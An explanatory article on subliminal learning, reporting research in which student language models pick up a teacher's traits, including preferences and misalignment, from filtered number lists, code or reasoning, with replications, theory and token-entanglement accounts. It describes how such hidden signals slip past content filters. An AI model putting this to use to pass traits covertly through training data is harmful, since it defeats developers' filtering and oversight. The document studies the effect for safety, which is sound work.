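# Subliminal Learning, the Transfer of Traits Between AI Models Through Unrelated Data

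## The first experiments and the terms needed to follow them

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In subliminal learning, one model, the student, trains on text written by another, the teacher, and acquires one of the teacher's traits, although the text has nothing to do with that trait. In the best-known case, researchers told a teacher to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it otherwise would have.

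A trait here is a tendency in how a model behaves. Saying that a model prefers or loves owls means only that it names the owl unusually often when asked for its favourite animal. Researchers use such preferences because they are harmless and easy to measure. The practical worry is about harmful traits. Developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which is cheap, and they try to keep harmful traits out by deleting objectionable text from the training data. If such traits can pass through text that contains nothing objectionable, deletion will not stop them.

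Alex Cloud, Minh Le and six co-authors first reported the effect in a July 2025 preprint titled *Subliminal Learning*. They were from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, the research group Truthful AI and several other institutions. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026, with a ninth author and a new title, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

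### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine the probabilities. Much of the later work relies on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with roughly seven billion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights and train them further.

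Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them on a very large body of text so that the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, for instance to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. An experiment's base model is the trained network that researchers prompt or train further to make a teacher or a student. Some papers call it the reference model.

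LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune. Developers freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a small correction to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the corrected matrix as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B is a tall matrix with only r columns and A a wide one with only r rows. The number r is the rank of the correction, and α is a constant that scales it. A square matrix of width 3,584, the width of Qwen2.5-7B's internal layers, holds about 12.8 million weights; a rank-8 correction to it has about 57,000. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open-weight models, and most replications copied them. Researchers disagree about how far the effect depends on LoRA.

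A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role or manner. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to its earlier behavior when the prompt is removed.

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on the text the teacher wrote. In soft-label distillation, it trains on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which hold much more information per example. The number experiments below used hard labels, so the student trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote.

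### Starting weights and random initialization

Some later disputes depend on the difference between random initialization and starting weights. Random initialization is the set of values a network's weights have before any pretraining. The starting weights are the values the student has when it begins training on the teacher's outputs, after all of its pretraining and usually a good deal of fine-tuning.

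Models can share a random initialization without sharing starting weights. Pythia, a family of small research models, includes examples. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the family, which now has ten versions of each of five model sizes, made with different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used several versions with 160 million weights. Some of these began pretraining from identical random values but were trained on the text in a different order, and so ended with different weights. If a student is made from one of these versions and its teacher from another, the two have different starting weights.

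Papers on subliminal learning tend to use "shared initialization" for either condition. For instance, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as succeeding mainly between models "from a shared initialization", and the teacher and student in its main experiments are copies of one fully trained model. Such copies share their random initialization, their pretraining text and its order, and their final weights, so an experiment on them can show that transfer happens but not which of these shared properties it needs.

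### Passing on a preference through numbers

Clark (2025) describes the original procedure in *Import AI 425*, a newsletter on AI research. The researchers made a teacher model, collected its answers to unrelated prompts, filtered those answers, and trained a student model on what remained.

To make the teacher, researchers either fine-tune the base model until it shows the trait or write the trait into its system prompt. The prompt for owls begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." It then describes owls as the model's favourite animal and instructs the model to fill its answers with that love. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the base model and differs only in its prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that the experiment with a prompted teacher is a special case of context distillation,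 in which a student learns to behave without a prompt as the same model behaves with one. The case is odd because all the training examples concern tasks that the prompt should not affect.

Those tasks involve continuing lists of numbers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reuses the original set of prompts and prints one. It opens with "Look at these numbers", followed by a random sequence of integers of up to three digits and instructions to continue it with no more than ten new numbers and reply with nothing else. The wording around the sequence varies at random, with more than five million possible combinations. Even ten thousand of the prompt-and-reply pairs the student eventually trains on would give a reader no reason to think of cats or owls. In a shorter example from Nief and colleagues, the prompt is "Continue this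 sequence: 145, 267, 389" and the reply is "412, 533, 654".

The filter in the number task mainly checks format. It removes replies that contain words, use the wrong separators or run too long. In some experiments, the researchers also use another language model to check for hidden associations. Blank and colleagues used a strict version of this second check. For the cat trait, they instructed the checking model to flag 9 for a cat's nine lives, 4 for its paws, 24 for its whiskers and the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters. Students trained on the remaining lists still acquired the preference for cats.

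The student is a fresh copy of the base model. It trains on the pairs left after filtering and never sees the teacher's system prompt. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reused the original code. In their experiments, each teacher produced 30,000 replies, of which 10,000 went into training after filtering. They then asked the student fifty differently worded questions, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", and collected a hundred answers to each.

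With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teachers had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. Both figures come from the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026).

### What the control students rule out

The 12% figure is for the control students, which go through the same training as the others but on numbers from the base model without the trait. If training on number lists were enough to make a model name owls more often, the control students would do so too.

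Even neutral training changes these preferences. Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked the probabilities that models gave to various animals while training on numbers from a teacher with no preference. The probabilities rose and fell, most of all for animals the model favoured at the start (the correlation was 0.87). Researchers who compared a trained model only with the untrained base model could therefore mistake this drift for transfer.

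Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred an animal other than the one being tested. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that, in Cloud and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B results, this barely raised the rate for the tested animal, except for one or two animals. So a general fondness for animals in the teacher's prompt does not explain the result either.

The match between the teacher's trait and the student's is looser than the owl example suggests, though. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with thirty different favourite colours, and did the same for animals and cities. They then measured how much each of the thirty possible answers had gained. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Across 900 such tests, some other answer gained more than the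 teacher's own trait in 75% of cases, and usually at least one of the answers that did so was closely related to the trait, such as a colour of similar hue. The teacher's own trait still gained the most about a quarter of the time, compared with the one in thirty expected by chance, so something specific does pass to the student.

Control students cannot show whether the filter removed every reference to the trait. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that meaningful references may have stayed in the data. Cloud replies in the same article that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which of them go with a given trait. In their replication, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to separate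 a panda-loving Qwen teacher's numbers from control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier can miss a lot, and the numbers must differ in some way or the student could not learn from them. But neither result is what one would expect if the lists contained a readable code for "panda". Together with the strict filter used by Blank and colleagues, these results make Hickok's explanation unlikely for the number task. It is harder to dismiss for richer kinds of text, where a topic can leave traces in many more ways.

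### Code, reasoning, misalignment and other base models

Clark reports that in the 2025 experiments, transfer also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer) instead of numbers. The researchers screened these data as well. Yanagisawa and colleagues later ran a version in which the teacher solved school mathematics problems. They trained the student only on solutions that had the right answer and did not mention the animal.

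Cloud and colleagues then tested misalignment instead of a favourite animal. Misalignment is a tendency to act or advise against what developers and users want, often harmfully. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code with security flaws, which was already known to make a model misaligned well outside programming, and had it continue lists of numbers. This time the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, 911 and 187, the section of the California penal code on murder. Students trained on the remaining data gave unethical and dangerous answers more often. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment in smaller open-weight models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

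One negative result shaped most of the research that followed. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the trait to a student built on the same model but not to one built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a message that any sufficiently capable model could pick up, the Qwen student should have acquired the trait too. The result suggests that the signal depends on the teacher and student being related in some way. Cloud and colleagues supported this interpretation with a theorem and a small experiment on networks that classify handwritten digits.

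This comparison cannot show which kind of relatedness between models matters for the transfer, because GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 come from different companies and differ in random initialization, pretraining text and final weights all at once. The published claims have also softened a little. In Clark's account of the preprint, the effect works only between models with the same base, whereas the *Nature* press release says "mainly". Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between models that don't share a base, though it is usually much weaker.

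### A replication in Qwen2.5-7B

Van der Weijden and colleagues note that OpenAI has withdrawn the service that let outsiders fine-tune its GPT-4.1 models, so other groups cannot repeat the main experiments on the original models. OpenAI also did not publish how the service trained a model. Replications on open-weight models therefore matter more than usual, and Qwen2.5-7B, which Cloud and colleagues had also tested, became the standard model for them.

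Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, report one of the clearest cases, with "cat" as the trait. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, given the usual system prompt with cats in place of owls. It wrote 15,000 continuations of number lists, and 14,853 passed a filter that allowed at most ten whole numbers between 0 and 999 and no other characters. The same model without the prompt supplied 14,770 control lists. The researchers trained models on up to 10,000 lists from each set, using rank-8 LoRA and ten passes through the data. They then asked each model ten questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

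| Model | Answers that named the cat, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1% |
| Control student | 2.9% |
| Student of the cat-loving teacher | 91.1% |

The base model named the cat about 60 times, and the student named it more than 1,800 times. The control student named it about as often as the base model did, so neither the training procedure nor the number task caused the increase. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

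The 91% shows how strong the effect can get in this model, but it is a poor guide to how strongly an arbitrary trait would transfer. The cat is a favourable choice. According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments on Qwen2.5-7B found transfer for only four animals (the cat, the penguin, the panda and the phoenix), and in their own tests the cat preference passed most strongly at rank 8, the rank Li and colleagues used. Ten passes through the data is also a lot; van der Weijden and colleagues made three. The baseline may also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate small check, Li and colleagues found that the base model chose the cat 14% of the time without the prompt, though a baseline of 14% would still leave most of the effect in place.

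The broader replication, by Van der Weijden and colleagues, had more mixed results. They tested ten animals in Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general result, but when the teacher preferred dogs, elephants or tigers, its student named that animal less often than the control student did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of the Trump-preferring teacher named him in about 78%. Preferences also transferred through chess moves instead of numbers, though less strongly.

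The same tests showed that training on numbers from animal-loving teachers disrupted the form of a student's answers as well as changing the animal it chose. About 99% of the control student's replies about animals were clean one-word answers. For students of animal-loving teachers, the share fell to about half. Most of their other replies didn't follow the expected form, and some of these discussed the preference instead of giving a single word.

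### Open-weight models with a weak effect or none

The effect is often weak in models other than Qwen. Van der Weijden and colleagues ran the same tests on Gemma 3 4B, from Google, and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral. The effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any kind of trait, with either numbers or chess moves. Nief and colleagues also found transfer in Gemma 3, but found none in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, even when they varied the LoRA rank.

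Yanagisawa and colleagues compared five models on both numbers and mathematical reasoning. They measured the probability that a reply to a question about favourite animals begins with the teacher's animal, averaged over animals and over the course of training. When a preference builds up late, this average is lower than a count of answers at the end of training would be. The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

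| Base model | After training on numbers | After training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 ± 1.1 | +1.1 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4 ± 5.0 | +1.0 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 ± 4.7 | +0.3 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.8 ± 0.2 | +0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +2.2 ± 1.4 | +13.3 ± 6.2 |

Control students changed by 0.1 points or less after training on numbers and by less than one point after training on reasoning. Yanagisawa and colleagues single out Llama-3-8B as the weakest case overall. Its change is tiny but consistent across animals, while the smallest Qwen model shows no measurable transfer through numbers. More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-7B took on preferences from numbers but hardly any from reasoning, while Gemma did the reverse, so no single ranking of models by susceptibility would fit both types of data.

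Whether a model counts as immune also depends on how researchers measure transfer. Zhao and Zhong measured relative changes in the probability of each answer, which can reveal shifts too small to alter what a model usually says. They found the same pattern of transfer among related traits in all five models. These included Llama-3.1-8B, from the family in which Nief and colleagues saw no effect on the answers, and an older 7B model from Mistral, the maker of Ministral.

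Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to avoid subliminal learning if someone could find out what makes Ministral resistant to it. Hu and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They recovered a written prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal from number lists that had failed to change a student, so the lists did carry the trait. They then altered the student's training by adding extra tokens to its system prompt in one variant, and by training only the table that turns tokens into the network's internal numbers in another. Both changes strengthened transfer and produced it in models that had shown no sign of it under the standard method. Van der Weijden and colleagues used identical training settings for all three of their models, so Ministral's resistance may depend on those settings as much as on the model.

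## Why a student with the same starting weights moves toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues' 2025 preprint includes a theorem about how a network's weights change when it imitates another network that began as its exact copy. The theorem applies to neural networks that learn by gradient descent, whether or not they process language. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Most tests of the theorem use small networks that recognise handwritten digits, because researchers can control all of their starting weights.

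### The theorem

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights slightly, perhaps giving it a trait. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent toward reproducing the teacher's output on some input. According to the theorem, this step cannot move the student against the teacher's shift, whatever the input is. As Madl (2026) restates it in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the student moves either toward the teacher or at a right angle to the teacher's shift.

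The proof is short. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, and Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, give nearly the same version of it. Let Δ be the list of changes in the teacher's weights. Let J be the table of how strongly each output on the chosen input responds to each weight (its name is the Jacobian). If Δ is small, the teacher's output has changed by about JΔ. The student still gives the old output, so JΔ is also the student's error. If the student reduces the squared error with a step of size η, its weights change by

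s = η JᵀJΔ

To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposing ones. Here it is

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

because a squared length is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's shift did not affect its output on that input. Madl gives the corresponding formula for a student that matches probabilities instead of raw outputs. An extra matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but it cannot make the result negative.

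The argument doesn't depend on the content of the input, so the theorem could apply to lists of numbers. It does require the student to start from the teacher's own starting weights, take a single small step of plain gradient descent, and train on the teacher's actual outputs rather than text sampled from them. The teacher must also have moved only slightly from those weights, because otherwise JΔ is a poor estimate of how its output changed.

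Moving toward the teacher's weights does not by itself guarantee that the student will behave more like the teacher. Cloud and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the teacher also took a single gradient step, which reduced its error on the trait. The teacher's weight change, Δ, then points in the direction in which that error falls fastest, so a small student step that points partly along Δ also reduces the error. A real teacher takes thousands of steps, and a student that moves slightly toward its final weights may not immediately show more of the trait.

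### An example with two weights

A model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, is enough to show why the shared start matters. Its output on an input x is x·θ, or x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂. Training has moved the teacher's weights from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so its output on the input (0, 1) has risen from 0 to 2. This rise is the trait. One student starts at (0, 0), as the teacher did, and another starts at (3, 2). Each takes one training step of size 0.1 to match the teacher's output of 3 on the input (1, 1), and neither trains on (0, 1).

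| | Student starting at (0, 0) | Student starting at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output on (1, 1) before the step | 0 | 5 |
| Weights after the step | (0.3, 0.3) | (2.8, 1.8) |
| Distance from the teacher's weights | 2.24, then 1.84 | 2.00, then 1.81 |
| Output on (0, 1), where the teacher's is 2 | 0, then 0.3 | 2, then 1.8 |

Both students get nearer to the teacher. In a linear model, a small enough step of imitation never takes a student further away, wherever it starts. The shared start matters because it determines what separates the student from the teacher. The student at (0, 0) differs from the teacher only by what the teacher learned, so moving nearer means acquiring the trait. The student at (3, 2) would have to move by (−2, 0) to reach the teacher, which has little to do with the teacher's own shift of (1, 2). This student already matched the teacher's output on (0, 1), and imitation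 moved its output away from the teacher's.

Even with a shared start, the guarantee applies to the weights as a whole, not to each behaviour. If the student at (0, 0) trains on (1, −1) instead, it moves to (−0.1, 0.1), which is closer to the teacher overall, but its output on (1, 0) falls to −0.1 although the teacher's rose to 1. If it trains on (2, −1), it learns nothing, because the teacher's output on that input is still 0.

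Whether the student moves toward its teacher also depends on the training method. Many of the experiments below use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. On the input (3, −1), plain gradient descent moves the student to (0.3, −0.1), whose inner product with the teacher's shift is 0.1. Adam with the same step size moves it to (0.1, −0.1), whose inner product is −0.1, so the student has moved away from its teacher. The theorem alone therefore does not explain the experiments that succeed with Adam.

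A linear example lacks most features of a real network. Its outputs always respond to its weights in the same way, whereas in a real network J changes as the weights change, and the proof holds only near the starting point. Corresponding weights also serve different purposes in two real networks with different starting weights, so copying one network's weight changes to the other would have a different effect. The example also has no internal layers. In a network with internal layers, different outputs depend on the same ones, so training one output can change another.

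### Learning to read digits from noise

The standard test uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues built a network with ten digit scores and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits from labelled images, and this ability is the trait in the experiment. Training also changes the teacher's auxiliary outputs, though they are not training targets, because they depend on the same internal layers as the digit scores. The network has no pretraining, so the student starts with a copy of the teacher's random initial weights. It receives images of random noise and learns to reproduce only the teacher's auxiliary outputs. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit scores.

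Li and colleagues ran a version with one internal layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Their teacher classified 96.4% of test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. In the table, the backbone is everything below the output layer, and its final values are called features. A head is the set of weights that turns those features into one group of outputs.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
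|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training at all | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, backbone frozen | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, both heads frozen | 73.11% |

The 75.16% accuracy is striking, and the 9.52% shows that noise and auxiliary outputs are not enough by themselves. The result with a frozen backbone is less informative than it looks, because imitation never trains the digit head. With the backbone also frozen, no weight that affects the digit scores can change, so the accuracy must equal that of the untrained network. The last row shows that changes in the backbone alone produce nearly the whole effect.

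### The kernel account

Li and colleagues also worked out how a correction to the auxiliary outputs reaches the digit scores. Write g(x) for the features that the backbone computes from an input x. The digit scores are D g(x) and the auxiliary outputs are H g(x), where D and H are the two heads. Let G(x) be the table of how the features respond to the backbone's weights. For a digit image x and a noise image u, define

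M = D G(x) G(u)ᵀ Hᵀ

M has a row for each digit and a column for each auxiliary output. Each entry measures how much one training step on an auxiliary output, using the noise as input, would change a digit's score on the image. Mathematicians call a table of how training on one example affects the outputs on another a kernel.

Now let both networks start from the same weights and take one step each.

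1. The teacher trains on the digit image with step size η′. Let e be its error there: the probabilities it gave to the ten digits, minus 1 for the correct digit. The step changes the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise by about −η′Mᵀe.
2. The student, with step size η, trains on the noise to reproduce this change.
3. The student's digit scores on the image change by about −ηη′MMᵀe.

The direction −e raises the score of the correct digit and lowers the others. Multiplying by MMᵀ can stretch or flatten that direction but can't reverse it, since e · MMᵀe = ‖Mᵀe‖², which again is never negative. So the student's scores on the image improve or stay the same. This result is closely related to Cloud and colleagues' theorem, but it concerns the digit scores, which researchers can measure directly.

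The argument works only if the same M carries the effect of the teacher's training from the digit scores to the auxiliary outputs and the effect of the student's training back. Networks with different starting weights have different tables, and the product of two unrelated tables can move the scores either way. Training would also push a student with different starting weights to remove the difference that existed between the two networks before the teacher learned anything, as with the student at (3, 2).

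### How many auxiliary outputs, and which inputs

M has only as many columns as there are auxiliary outputs, so Li and colleagues predicted that a student with few auxiliary outputs would learn little. When they varied the number from 1 to 100, accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off between five and ten outputs. The best students reached about 83%. A forum post in *zroe1's shortform* gives supporting evidence from a similar digit classifier, where training changed the student's last internal layer in roughly as many directions as there were auxiliary outputs.

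More noise images can loosen this limit. Brockers and colleagues got a student to about 83% with a single auxiliary output by giving it many more noise images. Conversely, with only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, extra outputs stopped helping at about 29%. The kernel formula allows for this because each noise image has its own M, and many narrow tables added together can cover many directions. Similarly, the two-weight model has only one output, but the teacher's outputs on two different inputs are enough to determine both weights.

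The type of input also matters. Li and colleagues compared random noise with real MNIST images, MNIST images with their pixels shuffled, and a single uniform grey image. Noise worked best. The real digits worked less well, even though the student is later tested on them, and the shuffled and uniform images did worse still or failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that noise excites many different parts of the backbone, while real digits resemble one another and excite fewer. This explanation fits the ranking, but they inferred it from accuracy and did not report measuring the kernels for each type of input.

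### From one step to many

In practice, the teacher and the student each take many steps on many images. Li and colleagues split the resulting change in the student's scores on a given digit image into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's training on that same image and keeps the form MMᵀ. The second arises because the backbone's responses drift as the weights change, so the teacher's table and the student's no longer match exactly. The third comes from the teacher's training on all the other images. Only the first part carries a guarantee. Li and colleagues argue that the other two behave like noise with an average of zero and cancel out over time, which is a reasonable guess, but the derivation does not prove it. They also checked the outcome over 1,500 steps of training. With shared starting weights, the student's steps pushed its digit scores weakly but persistently in the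 right direction, while with different starting weights the push stayed near zero.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained 100 students on three auxiliary outputs, each with a different random start that it shared with its teacher. The students' accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76%. At every step, they compared the gradient the student followed to imitate its teacher with the one it would have followed to get better at digits. The cosine between the two gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, was positive on 78% of steps. It averaged only 0.0075, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a network of this size (about 270,000 weights) typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative.

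An agreement this slight could be a by-product, so Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the imitation gradient pointed partly toward better digit reading, they subtracted that part. Average accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance, while the students learned to match the auxiliary outputs just as well as before. This is the best evidence that the small agreement causes the transfer. However, Kitkana and Arora left the gradient unchanged when it pointed away from better digit reading, so the intervention may have lowered accuracy more than a neutral removal would have.

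They also tried liminal training, a countermeasure from Yanagisawa and colleagues that penalises the student early in training for departing from the base model's outputs, then gradually relaxes the penalty. It weakened the agreement during the first pass through the data, but the students later caught up and reached 49%.

The teacher's distance from the shared starting weights also affects the student's accuracy. Zhang and Chen trained teachers at different learning rates, so some moved much further than others. As this distance grew, the students' accuracy first rose, because a teacher that has learned more gives a clearer signal, and then fell as the linear approximation broke down.

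Across many digit classifiers, Madl measured the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's total shift. Students with a larger cosine tended to learn more, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The theorem establishes only that the cosine is not negative.

### Which weights have to match

Li and colleagues concluded that shared starting weights are a strict requirement. But the student that failed to learn in their experiment differed from its teacher in every starting weight, including those in both heads. Brockers and colleagues instead gave the student new random values in one part of the network at a time and kept the teacher's starting values everywhere else.

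Replacing the starting values in the student's internal layers, even in all of them, weakened the transfer but did not end it, provided there were enough auxiliary outputs. Replacing those in the auxiliary head greatly reduced it. Replacing those in the digit head reduced accuracy to chance in every test, and Brockers and colleagues prove that it must. The digit head is never trained, so a random one is equally likely to attach any label to any group of features. Some transfer remained even when the student had one more or one fewer internal layer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network (a design specialised for images).

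The theorem can't explain these successes because the students didn't have the same starting weights as their teachers. Brockers and colleagues argue instead that a student has to reproduce part of the teacher's features if it matches the teacher's auxiliary outputs on enough noise, using the same auxiliary head. If the student also has the teacher's digit head, it can use that head to classify digits from those features. This explanation depends on what the student has learned by the end of training, whereas the theorem concerns the initial direction of its training. Shared starting weights are therefore sufficient to move a student toward its teacher at first, but they aren't necessary for transfer in this kind of network. A later section considers whether the same is true of language models.

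A shared start does not ensure success either. Brockers and colleagues widened the last internal layer while keeping the teacher and student identical at the start. As the layer grew wider, the student's accuracy rose at first and then collapsed in very wide networks, although the teacher's remained high. The collapse occurred mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted from its starting values during training. Freezing that head made the collapse much milder.

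The digit experiments use artificial auxiliary outputs that exist only to be copied. Zhang and Chen also tried a more ordinary setup. They trained a network on both digits and images of clothing, then retrained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned to match only the teacher's digit scores on digit images. A very narrow student network picked up about 41% as much of the confusion as its teacher had. Wider networks passed on less, and two small convolutional networks passed on practically nothing. In simulated quantum circuits, the paper's main subject, transfer was nearly complete. All these students shared their teachers' starting weights, but in the ordinary networks the teacher's confusion had little effect on the outputs the student copied.

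### How far the mathematics reaches language models

In the number experiments, a teacher made with a system prompt has the student's starting weights, so Δ is zero and the theorem, read literally, guarantees nothing. To apply the argument here, we have to assume that some small change in the weights would affect the outputs roughly as the prompt does, and let Δ stand for that change. Blank and colleagues provide some support for this assumption, since they replaced the prompt with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and still got transfer.

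A student trained on number lists also sees sampled text, not the teacher's probabilities. This is a smaller obstacle in principle than in practice. If the teacher draws its tokens at random according to its probabilities, the average training step over many samples equals the step the student would take if it saw the probabilities (leaving aside the effect of filtering). Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that 30,000 examples reveal enough about the teacher's probabilities to pass on its preference. If the teacher always wrote its most likely token instead, the student could not learn the probabilities this way.

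Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured how much less a student learns from sampled tokens than from full probabilities. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and checked how well the student recovered it. A student that saw full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while one that saw only sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands. The two students' first training steps were nearly identical, and both pointed only weakly toward the vector. In this setting, the direction of the first step was a poor predictor of the final result, unlike in Madl's digit classifiers.

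In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for slow accumulation of the trait in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each of the teacher's number lists by how much the trait prompt increased its probability under the model, and tested whether higher-scoring lists moved the student further toward the trait. For single training steps on single lists, the correlation was weak, between 0.05 and 0.27. Across ten students trained for 200 steps, each on lists from a different range of scores, it was between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of this increase is statistical, because averaging over many lists removes noise. Still, the pattern resembles Kitkana and Arora's finding of a tendency that is barely visible in one step but clear after many. Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem that guarantees movement toward the trait if the accumulated signal exceeds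 the accumulated noise, but it does not establish when this condition holds.

Li and colleagues extend their kernel account to language models more confidently. They treat the layer that produces the probabilities of all tokens as one auxiliary head, too large to restrict what passes through it. But this layer produces both animal words and numbers, so the two heads are no longer cleanly separated. Brockers and colleagues expect number tokens and animal tokens to behave roughly like separate heads, but they did not test this.

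Li and colleagues tested their prediction about input types by extending their cat experiment. The student named the cat in about 91% of its answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on replies to medical questions. They had predicted this order, with the least restricted inputs first. However, the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, and this lack of variety could have weakened the transfer as much as the subject did. The rule also doesn't hold for every model, since Gemma responded more to mathematical reasoning than to numbers.

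In another experiment, the student directly matched the teacher's final internal values on a random subset of the 3,584 dimensions. It named the cat about 88% of the time with 500 dimensions, 50 to 63% with two to five, and about 6% with one. So the trait can transfer through very few dimensions, as it did through few auxiliary outputs in the digit classifier, though a student that copies internal values learns far more per example than one that reads text.

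The theorem also leaves the failures in language models unexplained. It applies only to models that share starting weights, so it does not predict that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano would fail to affect Qwen. It holds most directly when training can change every weight by plain gradient descent, but transfer in language models is often weakest under those conditions. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the trait at all. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, got it to work by adding more data. They also trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. When they adjusted all the weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. With a rank-1 LoRA correction, the most restricted kind, it did so 87% of the time. The theorem is compatible with both results because it guarantees only that the student's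 first step will not point away from the teacher.

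## What in the number sequences carries the trait

An owl-loving teacher's numbers must differ from those of a teacher without the trait, but the difference is too subtle for a simple classifier to detect reliably. Researchers have looked for it in the frequency of particular numbers, in their order, and in a few positions where the teacher's choice depends on its trait. They also have to explain why learning such a pattern leads a student to name one animal rather than another.

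### Token entanglement

Amir Zur and colleagues at Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, proposed in 2025 that the trait passes through pairs of tokens that a model cannot fully separate. They call such tokens entangled. At its last layer, a language model has a list of internal values, h, from which it computes a score for each token i in its vocabulary:

score of i = uᵢ · h

A language model scores each possible next token i by taking the dot product of its final hidden state h with uᵢ, a fixed list of weights called the token's output vector. Higher scores become higher probabilities. If h shifts by a small amount ε along u_owl, the output vector of "owl", the score of any other token i changes by ε uᵢ · u_owl. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and h has only a few thousand entries, so the output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. The scores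 of some number tokens will therefore tend to rise along with the score of "owl".

On this account, the owl prompt raises the probability of "owl" and slightly raises the probability of the numbers entangled with it, so the teacher writes those numbers more often. The student learns to write them more often too, which raises its probability of "owl".

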